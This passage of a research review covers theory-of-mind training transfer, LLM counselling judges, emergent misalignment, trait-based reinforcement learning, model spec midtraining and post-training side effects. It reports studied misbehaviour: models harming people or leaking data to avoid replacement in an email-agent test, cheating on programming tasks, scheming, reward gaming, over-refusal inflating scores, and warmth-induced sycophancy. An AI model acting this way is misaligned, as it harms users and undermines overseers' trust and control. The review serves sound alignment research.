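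The main unseen dataset was ToMi, which contains short stories much like Sally's. The standard 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.7% on ToMi before training, 74.0% after reinforcement learning and 80.9% after supervised fine-tuning. The smallest model also improved, from 29.4% to 54.3% after reinforcement learning and 77.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Models of every size also became more accurate on unseen fourth-order questions and on ExploreToM stories that a language model had rewritten as natural prose.

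Size made more difference to the models' written reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the models with 3 billion parameters or fewer wrote much shorter answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers on Hi-ToM became 88.4% shorter, while its accuracy rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse".

To test whether the written reasoning was useful, the researchers gave it to GPT-4o-mini, another small model, which scored 30.5% on fourth-order questions without help. With reasoning from a 7-billion-parameter model, its score rose to 91.8%. It still scored 77.3% when the researchers removed the final conclusion, so the reasoning did more than state the answer. Reasoning from the 3-billion-parameter model raised the score to 76.2% with the conclusion and 55.8% without it.

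However, supervised fine-tuning on answers alone matched or beat reinforcement learning on most of the tests. A half-billion-parameter model trained this way outscored GPT-4o on ToMi, 77.8% to 62.0%, without writing any reasoning. Such a small model is unlikely to understand people better than GPT-4o, and Lu and colleagues suspect that the datasets contain patterns a model can exploit.

There was no sign of far transfer either. Reinforcement learning left scores on school mathematics problems unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning reduced them to almost zero.

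### Training on datasets that passed the audit

Zhong and colleagues argue that earlier experiments used bad training data. In June 2026, they repeated the comparison with the four datasets that passed their audit, using the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The reinforcement learning again rewarded correct answers and required the model to write its reasoning first.

On OpenToM, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 46.4% to 83.1% with supervised fine-tuning and to 89.1% with reinforcement learning. The 3-billion-parameter model improved from 40.6% to 77.4% and 83.0%, respectively. These gains were within the trained domain, so the researchers added three harder kinds of test.

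**Deeper nesting.** They trained the 7-billion-parameter model only on first-order questions and tested it on second-order ones. On OpenToM, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 65.3% with supervised fine-tuning and to 74.3% with reinforcement learning. On ToMATO, a dataset of conversations between characters, it rose from 62.2% to 81.7% and 84.8%, respectively. Unlike in the Hi-ToM experiment, second-order questions remained harder than first-order ones, as one would expect if the model were really reasoning.

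**New environments.** MMToM tests whether a model can tell what a person in a video believes or wants. After training on scenes in an apartment, the reinforcement-learning model scored 83.3% on new apartment scenes and an average of 80.9% in five unfamiliar settings, including outer space and a medieval castle. The supervised model's score fell from 74.3% to 67.0%. The reinforcement-learning model's score dropped by less than one point on OpenToM stories that GPT-5 had rewritten to take place in a hospital, a museum and an airport.

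Reinforcement learning on OpenToM raised the ToMATO score by 2.9 points to 70.4% and the ExploreToM score by 9 points to 71.0%. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the ToMATO score to 56.8% and left ExploreToM nearly unchanged at 63.5%.

As a further check, the researchers changed a word or two in the stories, such as "like" to "dislike", to flip the correct answer. The edits lowered accuracy on OpenToM by 7.9 points for the model trained with reinforcement learning and by 17.1 points for the one trained with supervised fine-tuning. Both models still relied partly on something other than the words that determined the answer, though some edits left the correct answer unclear.

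### Size, data or test design

The table shows only the tests in which the question format or the whole dataset was new to the model.

| Study | Parameters | Trained on | Tested on | Untrained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarangi and Salam | 7 billion | Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, in seven combinations | OpenToM | 59.2% | 56.9–61.8% | Not tested |
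| Sarangi and Salam | 7 billion | The same | FANToM list questions | 43.0% | 40.9–45.9% | Not tested |
| Lu and colleagues | 0.5 billion | Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | ToMi | 29.4% | 54.3% | 77.8% |
| Lu and colleagues | 7 billion | Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | ToMi | 54.7% | 74.0% | 80.9% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 7 billion | OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5% | 70.4% | 56.8% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 7 billion | OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62.0% | 71.0% | 63.5% |

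Model size can't explain why the results of the first two studies conflict. Both used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Lu and colleagues found gains on ToMi even with a model one-fourteenth as large.

Differences in training data don't explain much either. Sarangi and Salam trained one model on Hi-ToM and ExploreToM, the same two sources Lu and colleagues used. That model scored 61.2% on OpenToM, only 2 points above the original model. Lu and colleagues had more training questions, but their supervised results held up when they cut the number to 800.

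The two studies' results most likely differ because they used different tests. A typical Hi-ToM story contains sentences such as "Olivia moved the tangerine to the blue_pantry. Olivia exited the playroom." ToMi stories use the same sentence patterns, including the underscores and the irrelevant remarks about what people like. OpenToM's stories are written quite differently. A model that had learned Hi-ToM's patterns would therefore do better on ToMi but gain little on OpenToM, which is what the two studies found. The studies also used different reinforcement learning algorithms and different versions of the ExploreToM stories. Lu and colleagues did not run their models on OpenToM, which would be the obvious way to settle the matter.

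The June 2026 results are closer to Sarangi and Salam's than they first appear. ExploreToM, one of the two datasets used to test transfer from OpenToM, had failed the audit, so a gain there is hard to interpret. On the other dataset, ToMATO, training on OpenToM raised the score by 2.9 points, about 13% of the 22.5-point gain from training on ToMATO itself. Sarangi and Salam's best result on an unseen dataset was also a 2.9-point gain, on the FANToM list questions.

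Test design also affects which training method looks better. When Zhong and colleagues trained on ExploreToM, supervised fine-tuning slightly outscored reinforcement learning with written reasoning, as Lu and colleagues had found. Both methods lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Hi-ToM from 43.6% to about 35%.

The evidence therefore favours the dataset-habit hypothesis when the training data contains shortcuts. With cleaner data, the gains from training seem to persist with deeper nesting and in new settings, but most of them still disappear when someone else wrote the questions. An audit can also miss shortcuts that nobody thought to look for. These three teams trained only models from one 2024 family, with at most 7 billion parameters, so their experiments provide little evidence about how much today's largest models would gain from similar training.

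### Judging counsellors in another profession

Expert ratings of real skills may transfer better than answers to puzzles. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (Hallmen and André, 2026) used 195 role-played conversations from training programmes at one German university. Medical students advised a patient about a tick bite in 57 of them and a parent who was hesitant about vaccination in 53. In the other 85, trainee teachers talked to parents about school. Experts gave each student an overall rating from 1 to 5.

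The system first uses four small language models, with 12 to 30 billion parameters, to score the transcript for qualities such as empathy, paraphrasing and structure. These models were not trained on the experts' ratings. A simple statistical model then learns to predict the expert's overall rating from these scores and from measures such as tone of voice and smiling.

Hallmen and André measured success with Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if the system ranks the students exactly as the experts do and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. ρ averaged 0.53 when they trained the second stage on two sets of conversations and tested it on the third, but was 0.42 when they trained and tested it on different conversations from a single set.

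Other programmes' ratings probably work about as well as a programme's own, which is useful to a programme that has few ratings. The system trained on other programmes' data did better, partly because it had more training conversations (110 to 142 from two sets, compared with 42 to 68 from part of one set). With the amounts matched, it still scored 0.51. But when the researchers used only the language models' scores and tested both versions on the same small groups of conversations, its advantage shrank to 0.006.

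Disagreement between experts limits the score a system can reach here too. Two experts rating the same conversation gave exactly the same mark only 42–47% of the time. In the medical conversations, the system's ranking was closer to the expert's (0.49 and 0.52) than was the ranking by the people playing the patient or parent (0.33 and 0.47).

Much of the transfer probably comes from what the professions have in common. Doctors and teachers use different rating forms, but both forms reward active listening, paraphrasing and offers of support. In a form of expert prompting, the researchers asked one judge about qualities taken from the medical forms instead of general ones such as clarity and engagement, and its ρ rose from 0.32 to 0.42. The three sets also share a language, a university and a role-play format, and nobody has tested the system on a fourth set.

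### Why a good judge is not yet a good counsellor

A judge reads a finished conversation, including how the other person reacted, whereas a counsellor has to choose the next sentence without knowing what the reaction will be. Training can improve one skill without much improving a related one. One of Wang and colleagues' counselling models learned to sound empathetic but hardly improved at working out what people felt. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their tests, which measure whether a model can answer questions about other minds but not whether it can act on the answers.

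Hallmen and André recommend using the judge to decide which students' conversations to look at first, and they did not train a chatbot with it. If its predictions were used as a reward for training a chatbot counsellor, the chatbot could raise its reward without counselling better, for example by paraphrasing every sentence the user writes. This is because a ρ of 0.53 means that the judge accounts for only about 28% of the variation in the experts' rankings (0.53²). Most of the students it learned from received a 3 or 4, so it had few examples of very good or very bad counselling. It tends to predict marks near the middle, averaging 3.3 for students whom the experts gave a 2 and 3.9 for those they gave a 5.

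Some conversational skills transfer, though the best evidence comes from mathematics. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, to solve problems by talking to a teacher, another copy of the model that knew the answer and gave hints. The student earned a reward if it reached the right answer within four turns.

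After training on mathematics, the student also made better use of feedback on programming problems. It also improved at a kind of conversation it had not practised, in which a user reveals the details of a mathematics problem a little at a time. The original model solved 92.0% of these problems when it saw all the details at once, but only 62.7% when they came gradually. Training raised the score on gradual problems to 69.9%, closing about a quarter of the gap. Reinforcement learning on single answers, without any dialogue, raised it only to 63.7%, which suggests that practising dialogue helped.

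The model still tended to answer too soon. Cook and colleagues fixed much of this by first training it on dialogues with useful questions added, which made it more than five times as likely to ask for clarification when details were missing. Asking for missing details is part of understanding human context, and counsellors do it constantly. However, gaps are harder to notice in what a distressed person says than in a mathematics problem, where they are plain, because the person may leave out the most important fact without any sign.

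### Expert labels and automatically checked answers

Of the five teams that did any training, only Hallmen and André used expert labels, and they trained a judge. Sarangi and Salam, Lu and colleagues, and Zhong and colleagues rewarded models by automatically comparing their answers with an answer key. Cook and colleagues used mathematics and programming problems whose solutions a computer can check.

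Automatic checking is cheap and consistent, but it only works for questions with one right answer, such as "Where will Sally look?", and not for questions like "How should I reply to her?" Even in theory-of-mind datasets, questions about feelings are less clear-cut. On ToMATO, reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning on beliefs, desires, intentions and knowledge, but scored slightly lower on emotion, at 88.8% against 90.1%.

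These experiments are therefore most informative about the kinds of social understanding that least need expert guidance. Weak transfer from false-belief puzzles doesn't show that counsellors' or teachers' judgments would transfer just as badly, because those judgments cover much more than where someone thinks an object is. To find out, researchers would have to train a chatbot on expert judgments from one profession and ask experts in another to rate its replies.

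## Experiments on whether trained behaviour transfers across domains

Training models on false-belief stories mostly made them better at stories of the same kind. Training that changes how a model tends to behave, rather than what it can infer, may transfer to more domains. The shared-trait hypothesis is that a model's behaviour in many subjects depends on a few general dispositions, such as honesty or caution. Training on one narrow behaviour could then shift a disposition and change how the model acts elsewhere. For example, a model that learned from physicians to admit doubt about a diagnosis might also admit doubt about the meaning of a contract.

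The main evidence comes from OpenAI. In June 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, reported that a small amount of training on good behaviour improved a model on dozens of tests very unlike the training data. The work built on an earlier discovery about bad behaviour.

### How bad behaviour spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure computer code. The models then also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the models gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, and in 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

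In a control experiment, the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Since the code was unchanged, the difference probably lies in what the examples imply about their author, who would be careless or malicious to put security holes in another person's program but not to write them for a class.

This fits an explanation based on personas. A base model learns to continue text by many kinds of author, and bad examples may act as evidence that it should imitate a bad author. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found patterns of activity inside models that correspond to toxic personas. Strengthening these patterns increased misbehaviour on a wide range of tasks, as Jagadeesh and colleagues describe.

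*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested this explanation on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model. Removing a group of persona patterns throughout fine-tuning lowered broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to a model that had never received the bad training raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

The rival explanation is that the spread is an accident, because some of the weights that training adjusts for the narrow task also affect unrelated behaviour. If so, blocking the same patterns in the training updates should reduce misalignment, but it stayed at 26.6%. This result comes from only one model, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still calls the question contested. It also warns that the misalignment rate depends on the judge and the threshold, and may partly reflect a general loss of ability.

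A single disposition doesn't seem to explain all transfer across domains. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. When the researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity towards honesty, it became more honest than the original model on a separate test (75–79%, compared with 56%), but 21–24% of its answers were still misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes emergent misalignment as broad but uneven across questions.

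### OpenAI's beneficial-trait experiment

Jagadeesh and colleagues asked whether good behaviour can spread in the same way. They defined 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and fairness, and 12 domains, including health, education, law and engineering. A language model generated each training conversation from a description of a trait and a domain.

In one conversation, a user is writing a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a clinical trial that the chatbot cited earlier. The criteria for a good reply are that the model clearly retracts the claim, doesn't invent citations, and separates the evidence on Crohn's from that on ulcerative colitis, a related condition.

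The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two models from the same starting point, with the same amount of computation. The baseline was trained only on standard data. For the other model, trait conversations replaced 5% of that data. On new trait conversations, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline scored 0.406.

The more important tests were 53 evaluations that researchers built independently of the training data. They cover deception, cheating at programming, safety, health and other subjects. The table also includes a version of the model trained only on health conversations.

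| Trait data | Tested on | Evaluations improved | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 domains | All 53 evaluations | 44 | +9.1 points |
| All 12 domains | The 16 that use data from real users | 14 | +3.6 points |
| Health only | 19 evaluations outside health | 17 | +11.3 points |

Of the 53 evaluations, 30 showed statistically significant gains and three showed statistically significant losses. With that many tests, the usual 5% threshold would produce two or three false alarms even if training had changed nothing. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

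The paper does not name the three evaluations that got significantly worse, so readers can't judge whether the losses matter. It also gives no human scores for comparison. The results therefore show an improvement over the baseline, but not how much of any gap the training closed.

### Training in one domain and testing in another

The main model was trained on health conversations, which might explain its better health scores. To check, the researchers trained another model with no trait conversations about health or science. It still improved on health and mental-health evaluations, including some that use physicians' rubrics.

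They also did the reverse, replacing 5% of the standard data with health conversations that rewarded beneficial behaviour. Outside health, this model had 14 significant gains and one significant loss. One particularly large gain was on impossible programming tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating. The model scored 0.400 for avoiding cheating, compared with 0.136 for the baseline. On a general misalignment test from Betley and colleagues, however, it gained only 3.7 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

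Moving from health advice to programming changes both the subject and the task, so this counts as far transfer. But the evaluations still have something in common, because a chatbot that invents a clinical trial and one that fakes a test result are both being dishonest. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations may share such features with the training traits, and they regard this as part of the hypothesis. Their results are good evidence that honesty can carry over to new subjects, but much weaker evidence about skills such as working out what someone feels.

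The researchers also looked for signs of shared dispositions in 13 existing OpenAI models. If such dispositions were strong, a model that did well on one alignment evaluation should usually do well on others. Across 33 evaluations, the average correlation was only 0.107, though this was more than chance would produce. A single common factor explained 28% of the variation in scores, compared with the 15–21% expected by chance.

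### The same conversations with a different reward

The trait conversations were deliberately difficult, with conflicting interests, uncertain facts or pressure from the user. Practice on such conversations might help a model whatever it was rewarded for, so the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions.

This model showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. The improvement therefore came from the criteria used to judge the replies. This is encouraging for expert-guided post-training, since criteria are one of the main things experts contribute.

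But the experiment is only indirect evidence about expert feedback. The training conversations and criteria were machine-generated, and the paper does not describe clinicians or teachers helping to produce them. Physicians' judgment entered through the evaluations, such as HealthBench, which can measure whether a model has become more careful without having been used to train it.

The result could count against using experts for this purpose. If a language model can generate useful training data from a short description of truthfulness, developers may need clinicians mainly for what a general description leaves out. Nobody has yet run the same experiment with criteria from experts and compared the results.

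In a blog post about the study, Jagadeesh and colleagues add that models trained on a lot of health data do especially well on evaluations of alignment, safety and benefit. They give no figures for this and do not say how much of the data came from clinicians.

### Refusals and other explanations

A model can do well on many safety evaluations by refusing to answer. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time across a sample of alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday conversations, it refused 2.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the baseline.

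To find out whether refusals explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared scores on prompts where neither model refused. The table shows some of the results.

| Evaluation | Refusals, baseline → trait-trained | Change in score when neither refused |
|---|---|---|
| The seven traits tested, average | 2.9% → 5.2% | +19.9 points |
| Emotional reliance | 7.0% → 40.0% | +12.6 points |
| Mental health | 2.0% → 4.0% | +5.4 points |
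| HealthBench, internal version | 4.7% → 8.4% | +1.8 points |
| Scheming | 27.3% → 37.4% | +0.2 points |
| Deception in written reasoning | 11.5% → 17.7% | −0.3 points |

Scores still rose on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 11.0 points. But seven of the 20 measure traits that the training directly rewarded. Scores on the other 13 rose by only about 6 points on average, and the gains on scheming and deception disappeared. Refusals may therefore explain much of the improvement on some evaluations, though not on all.

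The result for emotional reliance, which concerns people who may depend too heavily on a chatbot, is the hardest to interpret. The trait-trained model received a perfect overall score and refused in 40% of cases. Refusing might be right for some of these users, but a lonely person could experience it as rejection, and the score doesn't separate appropriate refusals from hurtful ones.

Another possibility is that the model had learned to recognise tests and behave better on them. The 16 evaluations that use data from real users are a partial check on this. Their average gain was 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The two groups measure different things, so their gains are not directly comparable, but the smaller figure is probably a better guide to ordinary use.

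Differences in general ability may also have contributed to the result. The trait-trained model scored 4.7 points higher on difficult science questions and 7.1 points higher on a software engineering test, despite receiving less standard training. The researchers present this as evidence that trait training does not harm ability, but it could also mean that the trait-trained model was more capable overall for reasons unrelated to its dispositions. The paper's error bars cover variation between test questions but not between training runs.

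### Whether good training resists later pressure

A change in disposition should be harder to undo than a habit limited to one kind of question. To test this, the researchers told both models to play a bad medical adviser. On five health and mental-health evaluations, the baseline's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. Both improved by about the same amount when told to play a careful medical adviser, so the trait-trained model had not become generally unresponsive to instructions.

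They then fine-tuned the trait-trained model to give bad medical advice, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment. Its health answers scored 0.31 lower on HealthBench, but its score on general questions about its goals and behaviour fell by only 0.07. In a comparison model, these scores fell by 0.35 and 0.46. That model had received no reinforcement learning, however, so the protection might come from any long period of reinforcement learning, with or without the trait data.

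### Explaining the reason before showing the behaviour

Examples of good behaviour, like the counsellor's letter about the phone contract, often don't make the reason for that behaviour clear. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this ambiguity by giving the model the reason before the examples.

A model spec is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. In model spec midtraining, a base model is first trained on machine-written documents, such as memos, research reports and blog posts, that discuss the spec and explain the values behind it. It is then trained on examples of the behaviour.

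To show the effect, Li and colleagues gave two copies of Llama 3.1 8B different documents explaining a preference for cream cheese over Brie. One set attributed it to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things. The researchers then trained both copies on the same examples of cheese preferences.

The copy given the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the copy given the pro-American documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese examples covered none of these topics, so the documents had influenced how the model generalised from those examples.

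The team then tried the method on a safety test in which a model works as a company's email agent and discovers that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by leaking confidential information or putting an employee in danger. The training examples were all short conversations in which the model never had to act as an agent.

| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
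|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

On Qwen3-32B, training on examples with written reasoning eventually did about as well as the combined method, but it needed around ten times as much example data.

Models that had learned only rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify harm. Adding explanations of the rules reduced the rate of this misreading from 20% to 2% in Qwen2.5, while adding more detailed rules reduced it to 12%. If the same holds for clinical advice, including a physician's reasons for a criterion may help more than adding more criteria.

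The main limitation is that Li and colleagues did not test the method with reinforcement learning, which most developers use extensively. They also studied only one form of misalignment, as The Decoder reports in *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models. They pointed out that pro-American documents could make a model more pro-American without any help from the cheese examples. To show that the documents change what the model learns from the examples, one has to subtract their separate effect:

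combined effect = (both − examples only) − (documents only − neither)

Suppose a model takes pro-American positions 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 55% with examples only, 60% with documents only and 70% with both. The documents add 15 points when the model is also trained on the examples and 10 points when it isn't, so combining the two adds 5 points beyond the sum of their separate effects.

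Testing six models on two values gave 12 results. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and the other five were too close to zero to classify as positive or negative. For Llama, the combined effect was 16 points for pro-American values but −4 for affordability. Baines and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of this inconsistency may be noise, but the original experiment's result now looks less general.

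The safety result held up better. The researchers tested the models Li and colleagues had released and measured harmful-action rates of 3% for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3, close to the original figures. But in the team's own version of Qwen2.5, the rate rose from 6% to 31% when 2% of the examples contradicted the spec. When 20% did, it reached 67%, about the model's starting rate.

This is a concern for training on human judgments, because experts such as OpenAI's clinicians disagree on far more than 2% of cases. Ordinary disagreement could have a smaller effect, though, because the contradictory examples in the experiment all went against the spec, while experts' disagreements may partly cancel out.

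In another experiment, Baines and colleagues trained a model to assign crews to trading ships, using documents that described a charter of fair rules and examples that fitted both the charter and the cheapest choice. The model then followed the charter in 90% of new cases where the two conflicted. After the researchers changed 2% of the examples to favour the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter in only 13% of these cases. It could still describe the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. Similarly, the taarof models could define the custom but did not practise it.

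This team also ran the missing test under reinforcement learning. With supervised fine-tuning, documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points in a version of Gemma 4. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the documents raised it by only 8 points. The assignment task is simple and artificial, but the smaller gain suggests that the benefit may not persist in a realistic training process.

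Other attempts to teach values through documents have had mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training models on fictional accounts of AI systems behaving well or badly. The effects tended to fade after training on reasoning tasks and did not carry over to realistic conversations or agentic tasks. These results do not directly contradict those of Li and colleagues, who trained models on documents explaining a spec before training them on examples of the desired behaviour.

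Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found in *Alignment midtraining for animals* that the advantage of document training disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. By contrast, *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that fine-tuning on conversations gave Gemini 3 Flash traits that held outside the training data.

### Better dispositions and better reading of context

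To respond well, a model has to recognise what a message implies. A more careful disposition may change only how it responds, so its behaviour can improve without any better understanding of people. In one example from the OpenAI study, it is hard to tell whether the model's understanding improved or only its response.

A user says they are stopping their "benzo" this week. Benzodiazepines are sedatives, and stopping them suddenly can cause seizures. The user will be home alone but can call their mother. They say they don't need a doctor and ask only for calming films. The baseline suggests five films and tells the user to check in with someone if they feel rough. The trait-trained model warns about withdrawal and advises the user to speak to a doctor or pharmacist about reducing the dose safely. It adds that if they are already on a supervised plan, gentle films such as *Paddington 2* may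 help.

The longer reply is clearly safer. It warns of a danger the user didn't mention, and it allows for the possibility that a doctor is already supervising the withdrawal, which the user didn't specify. This looks like a better reading of the situation, but the baseline may also have been able to recognise the danger and simply answered the question it was asked. The trait-trained model may have learned to add a warning whenever someone mentions stopping a medicine.

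Pairs of similar messages would help distinguish between these explanations. A user who says that a doctor has supervised a gradual withdrawal and that today is the last dose needs much less warning. A model that reads context should give this user the films and perhaps brief encouragement, while one that has learned to warn would give both users nearly the same reply.

The study's scores do not settle the question either. Gains on the health evaluations were especially large for factual accuracy, avoiding errors and clinically appropriate advice, all of which a model could improve by being more careful. The trait closest to human context was "situational attunement", which means correctly reading the user's state and constraints and giving help they can use at that moment. The researchers trained the model on this trait, but it was not one of the seven they tested.

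Another example shows how caution and attunement can conflict. A user gets itchy, watery eyes and mild congestion every spring and asks for a definite diagnosis, not a list of possibilities. The baseline model's answer is hay fever. The trait-trained model's answer is that hay fever is the most likely explanation but that it can't diagnose the user for certain online. The second answer is more truthful about what a chatbot can determine, but the first is closer to what the user asked for, and many doctors would probably give it too for symptoms this mild and familiar.

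## What post-training can make worse

OpenAI's beneficial-trait training significantly lowered scores on only three of 53 evaluations, but other kinds of post-training have caused clearer losses. These losses can come from the experts' guidance, from the target that developers chose, or from fine-tuning itself, and better experts would prevent only the losses that come from their guidance.

### Predicting what people do

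*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts from 208,021 participants, with about 26 million responses across hundreds of experiments. Each transcript covers one person's whole session. The model reads everything up to a response and assigns probabilities to what the person might do next.

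The measure is negative log-likelihood, where lower is better:

negative log-likelihood = −log p(the person's actual response | the transcript so far)

In one task, people pressed a key to say whether a string of letters was an English word. One participant rejected "seaplane". A model that predicted this mistake would score better than one that predicted the right answer.

Base models predicted people's behavior better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. Binz and colleagues express the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. The difference averaged 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step and 0.07 for models trained to process images. These losses are consistent but small, since by the usual convention even 0.2 is a small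 effect.

The gap grew with newer models. For instruction-trained Qwen models, d was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same period, so the growing gap doesn't mean the post-trained models became worse in absolute terms.

### The check against over-confidence

Post-training tends to make a model more certain of its answers, and this alone could explain a worse score. Suppose that 70 of 100 people take "some of the guests left" to mean that not all of them did. Three models predict their answers:

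| Probability the model gives to "not all" | Average negative log-likelihood | Accuracy of its most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.61 | 70% |
| 99% | 1.39 | 70% |
| 40% | 0.79 | 30% |

The second model is over-confident, which more than doubles its negative log-likelihood. Its accuracy doesn't change, because it still gives the more common answer a higher probability. The third model gives the wrong answer a higher probability, so its accuracy falls.

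Binz and colleagues therefore compared accuracy on the experiments with a fixed set of choices. The post-trained models were less accurate too, so over-confidence may explain part of the loss but not all of it.

### Why a worse predictor can be a better assistant

A gambler who has lost ten times in a row may believe that a win is due. A model that predicts people well would expect him to bet again, but a good assistant would tell him that the odds haven't changed. Training a model to correct such mistakes could easily make it worse at predicting the people who make them, though for most users that would be an acceptable tradeoff.

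But some expert work requires predicting mistakes. A teacher has to guess which error a pupil will make, and trainee psychiatrists could practise on simulated patients only if the patients behaved like real ones. Interpreting a message also depends on knowing how people use words. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports that the average loss was largest in psycholinguistics experiments, at 0.18, compared with 0.12 in reasoning and 0.06 in economic games.

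The psycholinguistics average covers several experiments on implied meaning, such as how people interpret "some" and "or", but it also covers word recognition and free association, which have little to do with human context. So it is unclear whether post-training made the models worse at working out what people mean.

Binz and colleagues added facts about each participant to the prompt, such as age, nationality, education and clinical diagnosis, but this hardly helped. The effect on predictions ranged from −0.02 to 0.02, so missing background information was not what limited the models' performance, at least on these tasks.

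### How people behave and how they should behave

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) suggest in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* that the loss occurs because raters reward replies that are fair, cooperative and sensible. A post-trained model therefore predicts that people will act that way too, but in real negotiations they also bluff and retaliate.

The researchers compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games, such as bargaining over a sum of money. After they excluded pairs that gave unusable predictions, the base model's predictions correlated better with people's choices in 213 of 235 comparisons.

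The result reversed in simpler situations. Post-trained models won 57 of 71 comparisons on single-round games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. They also won most comparisons in the first round of bargaining (61 to 32), but lost nearly all from the second round onward (4 to 82), when players had begun to react to each other.

The mathematics of reinforcement learning shows how this could happen. When training maximises a reward r but penalises drift from the original model, the ideal result is:

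new probability ∝ original probability × exp(r / β)

β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a base model considers cooperation and retaliation equally likely, that raters give cooperation one more point of reward than retaliation, and that β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of cooperation by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 50% to 88%, even though real players may still retaliate half the time.

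Shapira and colleagues argue that this rules out a general loss of ability, which would make a model's predictions of people worse everywhere. Binz and colleagues, however, found losses in every type of experiment, including risky choices. But the two studies use different measures, and negative log-likelihood heavily penalises over-confidence while correlation mostly ignores it. *SimBench* (2025) found that base models were more accurate on questions that divided people and instruction-trained models were more accurate on questions where most people agreed, which fits Shapira and colleagues' account.

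Post-training doesn't inherently make a model worse at predicting people, because developers can choose a different training target. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier collection of human choices, and it predicted people better on tasks it had never seen (d = 0.28). In *OdysSim*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 base model to simulate human behaviour, and its reactions in simulated customer-service conversations were close to those of real users. These projects don't show that one model can both predict people and advise them well, but a developer could use a separate model for each.

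We can't infer much about expert guidance from either the loss or the remedy, because the models in both comparisons had received general post-training. Examples from counsellors or physicians would probably push models in the same direction, since they show how a professional should reply rather than what an ordinary person would do.

### Training a model to be warm

Warmth is closer to what counselling experts are asked to teach, and training for it has a more worrying side effect. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models: Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o. For the training data, they had GPT-4o write warmer versions of the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations. The instructions, which appear in the 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic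 makes them less reliable*, were to keep every fact the same and to sound like the user's "closest and most supportive friend".

The fine-tuned models then answered questions with known answers, and made more mistakes on all four tests.

| Test | Subject | Increase in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions, reworded as questions about a relative | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
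| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 points |

The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) gives the example of asking a model whether coughing stops a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a myth, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response".

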